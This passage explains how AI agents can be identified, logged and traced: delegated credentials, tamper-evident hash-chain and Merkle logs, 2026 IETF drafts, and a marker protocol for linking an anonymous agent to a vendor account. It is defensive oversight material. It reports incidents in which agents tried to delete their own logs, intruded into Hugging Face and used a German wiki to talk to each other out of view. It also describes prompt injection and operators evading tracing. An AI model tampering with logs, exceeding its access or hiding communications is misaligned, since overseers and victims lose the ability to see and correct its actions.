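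Sub-agents that exist for only a few seconds are harder to list. A company could register the orchestrator and its owner, then have the authorization server record each sub-agent when it issues that sub-agent a token. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes a similar method for platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives every agent a permanent identifier, and each customer has a separate issuer that signs its agents' token requests. An outside service can therefore link an agent to a customer account. Because the platform never reassigns identifiers, a new agent can't inherit an old one's permissions or be blamed for what the old one did.

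China is planning a registry on a much larger scale. Bengio and colleagues report that the country's internet regulator wants a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, capabilities and compliance certificates. This could help a company identify an unfamiliar agent, but only if the agent could prove that a given entry was its own.

### Should an agent have its own identity?

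Anthropic's engineers have left open whether an agent should have its own identity or act as its user. Acting as the user is simpler because the user's permissions already exist, so the company doesn't have to define a new role for every agent. Older services that can't read an "act" field also work without changes.

It also limits what users can do through an agent. The insider in the Five Eyes scenario could get the patching agent to delete the firewall logs only because the agent had broad rights of its own.

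Supporters of separate identities for agents point out that when an agent and its user look the same, investigators can't tell which of them acted, and staff may have to lock out the user to stop the agent. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, argues that agents should explicitly act on the user's behalf instead of acting as if they were the user. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a draft from Huawei, also proposes independent identities for agents. According to The Cipher Brief, a security framework from Anthropic recommends a unique identifier for each agent instance.

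Much of this disagreement disappears if a company separates an agent's name from its rights. The agent can have its own name and still be unable to do anything its user couldn't. Its rights are those that both parties have:

*R* = *R*(user) ∩ *R*(agent)

An agent can be limited to actions that both its own role and its user's permissions allow. Suppose an analyst may read logs, suspend accounts and open personnel files, while the agent's role allows it to read logs, suspend accounts and isolate servers. When working for her, the agent may only read logs and suspend accounts, so a hidden instruction can't make it open personnel files. If a trainee who may only read logs uses the same agent, it can't suspend accounts for the trainee. A service can apply this rule when a token identifies the user in its "sub" field and the agent in its "act" field.

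The rule doesn't work for an agent that starts on a schedule with no user. That agent needs its own rights and a named owner, so the case for a separate identity is strongest here. The company also has to decide what happens if the person who authorised an agent ends their session or leaves the company while the agent is still in use. Bengio and colleagues ask organisations to state whether the credentials then expire, transfer to someone else or need fresh approval. Fresh approval seems safest for sensitive work, since a new owner may not know what the agent does.

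### Valid keys and harmful actions

If the sub-agent follows an instruction hidden in a log entry, its token is still valid and its signatures still match. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as authenticating the container of an identity but not its content. The log store can verify which program is calling, but not what influenced the request.

Some researchers want to tie the credential to the model as well, by including a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters. This could detect a secret replacement of the model, because the fingerprint would no longer match. It would not detect a prompt injection, which changes what the model reads but not its parameters.

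Someone who steals an individual private key can sign requests that pass every check, and the records then point to the wrong operator. Investigators may confidently believe those records, whereas with a shared key they at least know they can't tell who acted. A security chip can prevent copying by holding the key and signing requests without ever releasing it. But an attacker who controls the agent can still have the chip sign requests for as long as that control lasts.

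If staff store an agent's private key in a container image and start 50 containers from it, all 50 appear to be the same agent, and the key can't show which one acted. The software that issues keys should give each instance its own key when it starts.

### Moltbook's accounts

A service can distinguish every agent perfectly and still not know how many people are behind them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that only about 17,000 human operators controlled them:

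1,500,000 ÷ 17,000 ≈ 88 agents per operator

The platform also leaked 1.5 million authentication tokens through a misconfigured database. If the tokens still worked, anyone who found one could have posted as another operator's agent. An account name was therefore weak evidence of which agent had posted and even weaker evidence of who was responsible.

Giving each agent its own key would have helped with the first problem, because a leaked token bound to a key is useless without that key. It would not have solved the second, since an operator can create 88 keys almost as easily as 88 accounts. Someone would have to verify the operator once and link every agent's credential to that operator. The company Vouched sells such a service, called Know Your Agent, modelled on the identity checks banks perform on customers.

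If credentials tied each agent to its operator, a platform could apply its limits to operators instead of accounts, so that someone with 88 agents could post no more often than someone with one.

The platform might not need to learn the operator's name. Jones and colleagues allow tokens to identify a person by a pseudonym. If an issuer gave all of one operator's agents the same pseudonym, the platform could count them together while only the issuer knew who the operator was. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that some IDs might disclose a user's identity only to government authorities. Anyone harmed by one of those agents would then depend on the issuer having verified the operator properly and kept the record.

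## Logs that reconstruct what an agent did

A credential lets a service decide whether to accept an agent's request. If the request causes harm, investigators need to know what the agent did, whose authority it used and what prompted it. They depend on logs set up before the harm occurred.

### What a record should contain

Suppose the purchasing agent pays a $48,000 invoice, and a week later the supplier asks where the money is. The agent has paid an account that doesn't belong to the supplier. A full record of the payment would contain these fields:

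| Field | Entry | What investigators learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and session | Purchasing agent, instance 12, session 804 | Which running copy acted, and during which piece of work |
| Authority | Token for the finance manager, payments up to $50,000 | Whom the agent was acting for, and within what limits |
| Input | Link to a saved copy of the supplier's email and invoice | What prompted the payment |
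| Tool call | Approve $48,000 to the account ending 3319 | Exactly what the agent requested |
| Policy decision | Allowed under the payment-limit rule | Which check took place, and its outcome |
| Result | Payment accepted, reference 55102 | Whether the request took effect |
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:07.300 UTC | Where the payment fits among other events |

If the log recorded everything except the agent's input, investigators could still confirm that the agent had a valid token, stayed within its limit and paid the account it had asked to pay. But they couldn't tell whether it chose that account because of a hidden instruction, an employee's request or its own mistake, and the company would need to respond differently in each case. If the log also included the email the agent had read, they could check it for a hidden instruction and search other mailboxes for the same message.

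Otsuka and colleagues point out that a tool call in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy decision behind it. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes separate identifiers for the request, the response, the policy check and the action. Investigators need the request identifier to tell from a log what started an event, and the response identifier to prove that a particular reply led to the agent's next step.

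It also matters when the software writes the record. An entry written after a payment can contain the word "allowed" even if nothing checked the payment beforehand. Programmers who had built software for the log format proposed in *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) pointed out that its first version had this weakness. The second version requires software to record a refusal before the action would have run. It also requires high-risk systems to make two linked records of every payment or other outside change, one of the decision beforehand and one of the result. If the harness crashes in between, staff can see from the unmatched first record that a payment may have gone through.

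### Joining records from several systems

The purchasing agent may hand the invoice to a sub-agent to read, and the mail server and payment system keep their own logs. To connect these records, the harness creates a random trace identifier when the task starts and passes it along with every call. Each system writes the identifier in its log, together with the number of the earlier record that led to the new one, called the parent. All the records in this table have the same trace identifier:

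| Record | Parent | Written by | Event | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Harness | The finance manager starts the task | 14:01:40.000 |
| 2 | 1 | Harness | The purchasing agent gives the invoice to sub-agent 5 | 14:01:41.200 |
| 3 | 2 | Mail server | Sub-agent 5 opens the email | 14:01:42.000 |
| 4 | 3 | Harness | Sub-agent 5 returns the account number | 14:02:05.000 |
| 5 | 4 | Harness | The policy check allows the payment | 14:02:07.300 |
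| 6 | 5 | Payment system | The payment system accepts the request | 14:02:07.100 |

Investigators can trace the payment back through its parents to the finance manager. Record 2 links the sub-agent to the agent that called it. If several sub-agents work in parallel, each has its own session in Sharif's format, and the parent's delegation record has to identify that session.

Record 6 contains the number of record 5, which suggests that the check allowing the payment came before the system accepted it. The timestamps show the reverse order, 0.2 seconds apart, probably because the payment system's clock was slow. Sharif requires systems to synchronise their clocks over the network and raise an alert if a clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds. Such an alert would have caught this error, but two agents can take several actions within 100 milliseconds, so investigators still need the parent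 links.

A compromised agent could leave out a trace identifier or attach one from another task. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) therefore assumes that nobody should trust the agent's own account. In its design, each service records the request it received and ties that record to the agent's credential. W3C Trace Context, an existing web standard, already passes trace identifiers between services, but Kühlewind and Birkholz say it would need extending to carry identity, delegation and the current state of the agent's authority.

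Reconstructing what happened is harder when several companies' agents are involved. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To find out which agent was at fault, the user needs records from all three. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that would make such logs consistent, or even compatible in format. They also cite a survey in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between agents.

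A supplier that receives a shared identifier may also learn roughly how large the customer's workflow is and which agents took part. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the list of earlier participants with an opaque identifier at a company's boundary. This protects the customer's privacy, but an outside investigator would then need the company's help to identify the participants.

### The 2026 IETF drafts

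These formats are proposals submitted to the IETF. Anyone can submit an individual draft, which expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, May 2026) requested a session to form a working group on auditing agents. It argued that system logs, tracing tools and authorisation records each capture part of what happened but don't connect across organisations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and work has continued through individual drafts.

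*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for an agent's prompts, tool calls, results and visible reasoning. Kühlewind and Birkholz name it as the main candidate for recording conversations in their broader design.

| Draft | What it proposes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Four kinds of record: conversations, actions, delegations and changes in authority | Individual draft; expires 11 March 2027 |
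| Sharif | A log format with 12 mandatory fields and a chain of hashes | Individual draft; expires 19 February 2027 |
| Birkholz and colleagues | A format for full conversations | Individual draft from 31 August 2026 |
| Hood | Linked identifiers for agents, owners, requests, checks and actions | Individual draft; stated expiry date of 22 November 2026 has passed |

The drafts disagree on some basic choices. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit log, whereas Birkholz and colleagues record the conversation. But the drafts have many fields in common, so an operator can start collecting those fields now and convert them if a standard emerges.

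### Detecting changes to a log

An intruder, or an employee with something to hide, may want to alter the payment record. Hashes can reveal such changes. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string, and even a tiny change to the record produces a different string. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before. If *r* is an entry, *H* the hash function and *h* the hash stored in an entry, then:

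*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Correcting entry 501 changes its hash too, so the person has to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. By Sharif's estimates, someone who controls the whole log could recompute the hashes for a million unsigned entries in less than two minutes. Deleting the last ten entries is even easier, because the remaining chain still matches.

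The operator therefore needs to keep a recent hash somewhere the intruder can't change it. Sparysh and Verteletskyi (2026), in *PALA-1 Audit Records*, describe publishing the latest hash to an outside witness. Anyone who later rewrites the chain will produce a different hash from the published one. Changes made before publication can still go unnoticed, so publishing every few minutes protects the log much better than publishing once a month.

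A hash chain is an inefficient way to prove that one entry belongs to a long log. An auditor who has only the latest hash would have to recompute the chain from that entry to the end. In a log of a million entries, that averages about 500,000 entries, or 325 MB at 650 bytes each. Those entries may include records the auditor has no right to see.

A Merkle tree solves this problem by hashing entries in pairs. Software hashes each entry, combines neighbouring hashes and hashes the result, then repeats the process until one hash remains, called the root. With eight entries, an auditor can check entry 3 using three other hashes:

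1. Combine the hash of entry 3 with the hash of entry 4.
2. Combine the result with the hash covering entries 1 and 2.
3. Combine that result with the hash covering entries 5 to 8, and compare the final hash with the published root.

If they match, entry 3 was in the log. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a million entries, the number needed is:

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9, or 20 hashes

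At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 640 bytes instead of 325 MB. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses Merkle trees. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) describes its hash chain for agents as a simplified linear variant of those logs. A chain is easier to build and is adequate for a company that checks its whole log internally, but a tree is better for an outsider who needs to verify a single payment.

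Neither method proves that an entry is true or that the log is complete. If a faulty harness records a payment to the supplier when the money went elsewhere, the hashes will still match, and an action that nobody recorded has no entry to check. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among everyone involved.

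Independent logs can reveal some omissions. If the payment system lists 412 payments by the agent and the harness lists 409, staff need to explain the three-payment difference. A break in a chain also needs investigating, though it isn't necessarily a sign of wrongdoing. Hood would treat every break as evidence of forgery or omission. Sharif recognises that crashes and storage faults can also cause breaks, and requires the software to add an entry documenting the gap.

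### Who can write to the log

An agent that can edit its own log can delete the evidence of what it did, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do in July 2026. ASD and its partners advise operators to run agents in environments with no write access to logs, and to hold any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. Either measure could have saved the firewall logs in their patching scenario.

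The harness, a gateway or the service that receives the request can write the log instead of the agent. Sharif lets agents write their own records only at the lowest levels of trust, and recommends that an independent recorder sign its entries with a separate key. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) similarly has the platform that runs the log sign the entries recording an agent's identity, so the agent can't forge them without the platform's key.

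This protects the log from the agent but not from the operator. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, points out that operators can alter logs they control, and proposes that an independent party hold the evidence. Sharif suggests keeping two copies. The operator uses one for everyday searches, while a compliance team or outside auditor controls the other, which accepts new entries but no changes to existing ones. They compare the copies hourly or daily. A company that investigates only its own agents may find this excessive, but a customer disputing a payment has good reason to want it.

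### Stated reasons and recorded actions

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, which can help investigators work out what went wrong. But Birkholz and colleagues warn that this written reasoning may differ from the process that produced the action. The model writes both the explanation and the tool call, so the explanation isn't an independent check on the call. The payment system's record is stronger evidence because separate software recorded the request.

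For example, the purchasing agent might write that it checked the account number against the contract. If the contract archive has no record of a request from the agent, and the contract doesn't appear in the agent's saved input, the agent almost certainly didn't check. ASD and its partners recommend monitoring for such mismatches between stated intentions and behaviour.

Otsuka and colleagues note that even an accurate audit trail can't establish whether an agent's intent was legitimate. The log can show that the agent skipped the contract, but perhaps not whether it was careless or following a hidden instruction.

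### Storage and retention

Compact records take up little space. Sharif estimates that an agent making 10,000 records a day needs 10 to 20 MB of storage a day, or 3.6 to 7.2 GB a year. A hundred such agents would need 360 to 720 GB a year, which compression could reduce to between 36 and 144 GB. Preparing, hashing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds, so a million records a day would use roughly half an hour of processor time. A timestamp from an outside authority takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so Sharif recommends requesting timestamps for batches of records.

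Full conversations take much more space because the harness sends the model its earlier context again at every step. Suppose a task has 50 steps and each adds 4 KB of text. A log that saves the whole input every time stores:

4 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 5,100 KB

A log that saves only the new text takes 200 KB, about 4% as much as one that saves the full text at every step. It loses nothing as long as it records the order of the steps and any text the harness removed. At a million steps a day, saving the full text would take about 100 GB a day, or more than 36 TB a year.

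ASD and its partners warn that long reasoning chains and large contexts make logs bulky and repetitive, so useful signals are harder to extract. They recommend storage-efficient logging that keeps the critical information. One approach is to store compact action records separately from the reasoning and link the two. Staff can search the actions for unusual payments or destinations, then read the reasoning only for the few that look suspicious. Anthropic used a similar two-step search to look for past incidents.

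Operators also have to decide how long to keep each kind of record. Birkholz and colleagues list several minimum periods, including the payment card industry's requirement to keep logs for 12 months, with three months immediately available. Some laws also require operators to keep logs. Incidents can be discovered late, which is another reason to keep logs for longer than a few weeks. Anthropic, for example, could not have found its January incident in logs kept for only 90 days. An operator could keep recent records in a searchable database and move older ones to cheaper compressed storage.

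### Secrets in the log

An agent's inputs and results may contain passwords, access keys and customers' personal details. A log that copies all of them gives an intruder one place to steal them from. Sharif's format stores hashes of this material in the audit log and keeps any raw text that staff need in a separate system with tighter access. Investigators need some of that text because, although a hash of the supplier's email can confirm that a saved copy is genuine, they can't recover the hidden instruction from the hash if nobody kept the email.

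Hashing also protects short secrets poorly. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, and at Sharif's estimate of 0.01 milliseconds per hash, an intruder could try them all in about 10 seconds. Operators should remove passwords and codes before they reach the log, and use a secret key when hashing other short values, such as account numbers.

Removing a secret from the log is difficult because any change breaks the hash chain. Sharif solves this by replacing the entry with a marker that contains the reason for deletion and the original hash, so the rest of the chain still verifies. But anyone who can create these markers can also destroy evidence, though the deletion remains visible. The operator should therefore require a person to check that no open investigation needs the entry before approving each deletion.

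## Tracing an agent that carries no identification

An operator's logs are of little use to an outsider who doesn't know whose logs to ask for. Suppose an unknown agent sends an online shop millions of requests an hour and slows the site. The shop's staff can see each request and the network address it came from. If the agent uses a hosted model, the model's vendor can see its input and output, the time of each call and the customer account behind it. But the shop doesn't know which vendor to ask or which account to ask about, and the vendor can't see what the agent is doing to the shop.

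*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the task of closing this gap "agent attribution" and argues that agents are anonymous by default. People tend to leave identifying traces, such as registered accounts and habits that others recognise. An agent can send messages and call services through the same interfaces as anyone else, but nothing in those actions links them to its operator's account with the vendor.

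Credentials make an agent traceable only if its operator chooses to use them. Participants in a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) warned of a growing "traceability crisis", because today's login and logging practices are based on the assumption that an identifiable person is behind each online action.

### How the Hugging Face intruder was identified

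When Hugging Face announced the July 2026 intrusion on 16 July, it described thousands of actions that the agents had taken from many short-lived sandboxes, using a harness that seemed to come from security research. But it did not know which model the agents used, or even whether the model was open-weight or a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without naming an operator.

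OpenAI had the other half of the evidence, including the agents' written reasoning, but didn't know it concerned Hugging Face. It had begun its inquiry because of attacks on its own network, and it says those attacks played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. If the agents hadn't attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to investigate.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders went through files they had saved from an account the agents had used for storage at another company. They found Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison's favourite detail in the timeline is that OpenAI discovered its responsibility through this routine request to cancel credentials.

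The credentials showed only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Two further matches made the case much stronger, as Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's internal package server and the same storage account.

Hugging Face may therefore have had a clue to the operator before OpenAI called. OpenAI's report does not state when Hugging Face found the server's name or whether anyone there recognised it. Nine days passed between the agents' first command on a Hugging Face server and the discovery of who was running them. The two companies made the connection by comparing their findings, and neither had a procedure for finding the other.

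### Network, payment and platform records

Investigators usually trace online activity from one company to the next. A website's logs contain the visitor's network address, which investigators can use to identify the company that provides the connection or rents out the server. That company may have records of which customer was using the address and how the customer paid. If the visitor had an account, the website may also have an email address and login history.

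| Record | What it can identify | Where the trail may end |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The hosting company, which may know its customer | A cloud company with many customers, if it won't disclose which one |
| Payment | The person or company that paid for a server or account | A payer who isn't the operator |
| Platform account | Other activity by the same account holder | An account with no verified identity |
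| Names and text left in public | Activity on several sites that probably has one source | A name that anyone could have chosen |

In September 2026, researchers used several of these records to identify agents that had been posting on DSEWiki, an old German-language wiki for software developers. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, describes about 18,000 posts in which agents shared answers to a web research task. People had edited the wiki only 20 times in the previous decade, so the agents' activity was easy to distinguish.

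According to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), about 98.5% of the agents' edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. The researchers also recorded visits from addresses associated with OpenAI. Many agents had names that referred to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably deployed the agents internally.

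OpenAI did not confirm this at first. In ABC Color's *Agentes de OpenAI usaron una web alemana para comunicarse entre ellos* (2026), a spokesman said the company was reviewing the findings and would not call the episode a hack, but did not say whether the agents were its own. Microsoft could presumably have checked which customer was using the addresses, but the researchers had only public information.

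Their reasoning can be set out as odds. Suppose they began by thinking it equally likely that the agents belonged to OpenAI or to someone else. If OpenAI's agents would always use Azure, and one in five other operators would, the Azure addresses make OpenAI five times as likely as before. If the names are ten times as likely to come from OpenAI's agents as from anyone else's, the odds become:

1 × 5 × 10 = 50 to 1, or about 98%

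These figures are invented, but they show how such evidence adds up and where it can mislead. The researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, but the edits aren't thousands of separate clues about the operator, because one operator would probably use the same cloud for all of them. Multiplying the two invented figures also assumes that the clues are independent, but someone who wanted to frame OpenAI could have rented servers from Azure and chosen the names to match. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology workshop thought that attribution based on probabilities might become essential, but it needs care to avoid these errors.

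Similar evidence can connect activity on several sites. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that investigators found between 18 and 23 affected sites by matching usernames, times, identical text and unusual research questions, including one about cancer rates in Iowa. Such matches suggest that the same group of agents visited all the sites, but they don't identify who ran the group. By then, OpenAI was stressing that the conduct was far less serious than the Hugging Face breach, and in doing so it came close to accepting that the agents were its own.

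Public records also helped outsiders reconstruct the Hugging Face intrusion. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how a team collected millions of addresses from a link-shortening service and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code that agents had left there. One piece scanned Hugging Face's internal network and another referred to OpenAI's internal package server, so the team suspected a connection with the July attack. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its evidence, but it had not known about the links, which had been public for more than two months.

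The link-shortener team needed about two weeks to collect and decode its evidence, and OpenAI had already admitted responsibility for the attack. The wiki researchers benefited from agents that used their company's name. Ordinary investigation can succeed, but it takes skilled people a long time and depends on what the agents leave behind. It would be hard to repeat for thousands of small incidents, such as an agent that harasses one person or overloads one shop.

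Chocron and colleagues add that even a successful investigation may identify the wrong kind of account. Investigators can't learn from an agent's email address or social media profile which customer of a model vendor is running it. The vendor can't easily help either if it receives only a report that some agent caused harm, because it has nothing to search for.

### A marker in what the agent reads

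The protocol that Chocron and colleagues published in May 2026, and later revised, gives the vendor a distinctive piece of text to search for in its records. An agent has to send what it reads to its model, so if the text is on a page that the agent visits, it should soon appear in those records.

In the shop example, it would work as follows:

1. The shop reports the flood of requests to an authority, which could be a police force or an approved company. The authority checks the report and chooses a marker, such as a random product code.
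2. The shop includes the code in its next reply to the agent. Its software records that the agent received the reply at 14:02.
3. The authority sends the code and the time to each vendor that takes part in the scheme.
4. Each vendor searches the text that its models received at around 14:02.
5. A vendor that finds the code reviews the session and identifies the account. It can then warn the operator or suspend the account, or give the account details to the authority if the law allows.

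The operator doesn't have to register the agent or otherwise cooperate. The vendor doesn't need to know in advance which agents might cause trouble, and it doesn't have to reveal its customers' identities to every website they visit.

The protocol requires trust in the other two parties, the authority and the vendor. A dishonest authority could use it to find out who read a particular page, so vendors would accept requests only from registered authorities and log each request. Which authorities should qualify is a legal question. Vendors must search honestly and not warn a suspected criminal about the investigation.

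Delivering the marker is easy when the agent contacts the victim or answers messages. Otherwise, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next. An agent that harasses one person will probably return to that person, and one working through a company's staff list will probably contact the next name. If the only known pattern is that the agent tends to attack a certain type of organisation, the authority may have to place markers at several organisations of that type and wait.

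A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a vendor adds to a model's output so that people can later recognise text from that model. It might show which model wrote a harassing message, but millions of customers may use that model. A marker instead goes into the input of one session, which belongs to one account.

The recorded time keeps the search small. If a vendor handled 14.4 million sessions a day, spread evenly, about 100,000 would fall within any ten minutes. Searching a whole month would cover 432 million sessions, or 4,320 times as many. In a test with up to 13,000 sessions, Chocron and colleagues found that search time rose in proportion to the number of sessions. They halved that time by searching the numerical form in which vendors already store text for their models. A vendor's logs are far larger than those in the test, but the vendor can divide them among many computers.

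### Exact text and recognisable meaning

An exact-text marker is a string that the vendor matches character by character. It can be a random code, a reference number or an invented file name. Some of the tests used a standard random identifier with about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so an unrelated session would practically never contain the same one by chance.

The authority can sometimes use a passage that the agent has already read instead of inventing a string, if the passage is long enough to be unique among the sessions in the search window. A victim who kept good logs may therefore be able to supply a marker after the event.

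A meaning-based marker is a feature that a reader would recognise in many wordings, such as a speaker's habit of appealing to authority, a recurring topic or the style of a small charity's website. The vendor uses a classifier to estimate whether each session contains the feature. Meaning-based markers are useful when the agent's software summarises a page before the model reads it, or when a random code would look out of place in a conversation.

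Such features also occur in innocent conversations. Many involve someone who appeals to authority, for example, so a single feature is weak evidence. The authority therefore chooses several features at random from a longer list and puts all of them in the content. The vendor reports a session only if it contains at least a set number of them.

### The chance of a false match

Let *k* be the number of features the authority plants and *m* the number a session must contain to match. If each feature appears in an ordinary session with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that an ordinary session matches is:

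P = Σ C(*k*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *i*), summed from *i* = *m* to *k*

Here C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* features from *k*. With nine features, each present in 10% of ordinary sessions, and a threshold of seven:

- exactly seven features: 36 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9² = 0.000002916
- exactly eight: 9 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9 = 0.000000081
- all nine: 0.1⁹ = 0.000000001

The total is about three in a million. A search of 100,000 sessions would produce 0.3 false matches on average, so most such searches would produce none.

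A stricter threshold reduces false matches but makes the vendor more likely to miss the right session. If the vendor's classifier detects each planted feature 90% of the time, again independently, the figures are:

| Features required | Expected false matches in 100,000 sessions | Chance of finding the right session |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 89 | 99.9% |
| 6 of 9 | 6.4 | 99.2% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.3 | 94.7% |
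| 8 of 9 | 0.008 | 77.5% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.0001 | 38.7% |

A vendor whose staff can review a handful of sessions might prefer a threshold of six, which would find almost every marked session but also produce about six false leads. Chocron and colleagues intend the search to give people a short ranked list to review, not to suspend accounts automatically.

Real features, however, are not independent. A conversation in which someone sounds urgent is also more likely to include threats and appeals to authority. Chocron and colleagues therefore measure false matches directly instead of assuming independence.

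Their results allow a rough check on the formula. In one test, the classifier found an average of 3.3 of 28 possible features in an unmarked session, about 12%. With seven planted features and a threshold of five, the formula predicts false matches in about 0.04% of sessions. The measured rate was 1.9%, nearly 50 times as high. Some features are also more common than others, which may explain part of the difference. A vendor that relied on the formula could expect about 40 false matches in 100,000 sessions and get about 1,900.

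### Results in three settings

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on conversations, web pages and agents attempting security challenges. In each setting, they also measured how well it worked when the operator tried to avoid being traced.

A language model wrote the conversations, which included customer support, scams and harassment. For the web tests, the researchers took 10,000 English pages from a public archive and added markers to them. The security tests used 15 small websites with deliberate flaws, which an agent had to exploit to find a hidden answer. The table covers meaning-based markers. Its first two rows come from the original experiments and the last from the revised ones.

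| Setting | Features planted; required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions that matched | Found despite attempts at avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20; 7 | About 100% | About 1% | More than 97% |
| Web pages | 5; 3 | Nearly 100% | None of about 7,000 | 82% |
| Security challenges | 7; 5 | 100% | 3.8% | 97%, or 84% when the operator knew the list of possible features |

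The detection rates are high, but the false-match rates matter more. A search of 100,000 conversations would return, along with the right session, 1,000 wrong ones at a 1% false-match rate and 3,800 at 3.8%. A vendor could not investigate that many customers over one complaint, although ranking the sessions by the number of matching features would help. The web result is more promising, but zero false matches in 7,000 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.04%, or 40 in 100,000.

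Exact-text markers did much better against operators who weren't trying to hide. In the conversations, the vendor found nearly all the marked sessions with almost no false matches. Web pages were harder because an agent's software often simplifies a page before the model reads it. Even under the harshest ordinary processing, each marker in the visible text reached the model more than 60% of the time. A shop that gets many requests from the same agent could try again.

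The revised experiments used many more conversations, 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked. The researchers set the classifier so that it wrongly reported each feature in 0.5% of unmarked conversations. With nine planted features and the more determined of two attempts at avoidance, the vendor still found 92% of marked conversations when it required two features for a match, but only 47% when it required four. If false reports were independent, requiring two features would produce about 88 false matches in 100,000 unmarked conversations, and requiring four would produce fewer than one. An authority facing a determined operator therefore has to accept either more false leads or more missed conversations.

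Trying to avoid tracing can also harm the agent's own work. In a security test with exact-text markers, agents solved 23 of 45 challenges normally and only 4 of 45 when their operator tried to prevent tracing. Chocron and colleagues regard this trade-off as the protocol's main strength, because an operator can't discard everything that might be a marker without losing information the agent needs. The evidence is weaker for meaning-based markers. In the original tests, the success rate fell from 42% to 31%, but with so few runs the gap could be due to chance.

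There are other reasons to treat the figures as early estimates. The results for the security challenges imply that each condition had only 32 marked sessions, so a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of around 90%. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the classifier's sensitivity for that test after seeing the results. In the original conversation tests, one small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, wrote the conversations, inserted the features and supplied the internal data that the classifier read. Detection might be less reliable with real people and a mixture of models.

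### Could markers have identified the July agents?

Hugging Face would not have needed to plant anything, because it already had a detailed log of the attack. On 16 July, investigators could have given the main vendors a unique string that one of Hugging Face's servers had sent to an agent, along with the exact time it was sent. If OpenAI had found the string that day, it would have known about its agents' role four days earlier.

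The intrusion at Hugging Face was already over by then, but the agents did not reach OpenAI's stored secrets until 19 July. An earlier match might have prevented that. It would also have given OpenAI a reason to examine activity that its staff had noticed but not understood.

However, the agents came from OpenAI's research tests, not from a customer. A search limited to customer accounts would have found nothing, so OpenAI might have wrongly told Hugging Face that its models weren't involved. Vendors that join such a scheme would also have to search their internal training and testing records.

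The time window would also have been essential because a search without one might have led back to Hugging Face. The company first tried to analyse its log with commercial models, so it sent the agents' commands, and perhaps the servers' replies, to several vendors itself. The same problem could arise whenever a victim pastes a suspicious message into a chatbot or asks an agent to investigate an attack.

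A match proves that a session received the marked text, not that it caused the harm. A search engine's agent or a curious customer may read the same public page. The shop can reduce the risk of matching an innocent session by giving every visitor a different code, but the vendor still needs to check whether the session contains the requests the shop complained about.

### Where the vendor's records end

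Because a victim usually doesn't know which model an agent uses, the authority has to ask many vendors. The search will miss the agent's session if its vendor refuses to take part or deletes its customers' text before the request arrives. Each extra vendor also adds sessions that could match by chance. If ten vendors each searched 100,000 sessions, the 0.3 false matches in the worked example would become three.

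The account a vendor finds may belong to an intermediary, such as a company that sells ready-made voice agents built on the vendor's model. That company would then have to search its own records for the customer. Even the customer may not be to blame, since someone could have stolen the account's key or taken over the agent through prompt injection. Investigators would then return to payment and login records to establish who was in control.

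Large groups of agents are even harder to trace. The link-shortener investigation counted about 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack. A marker identifies the session that read it, so the authority might need many matches to show that the agents belonged to the same group. Chocron and colleagues left campaigns spread over several sessions or accounts to future work, and did not fully test cases where an authority must predict where an agent will go.

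The protocol does not work if the operator runs the model on its own machines, because no vendor receives the text. It can still work with an open-weight model if the operator pays a company to host it, as many do, because that company can search its records like any other vendor. But Hugging Face ran an open-weight model locally during its investigation, and an attacker could do the same.

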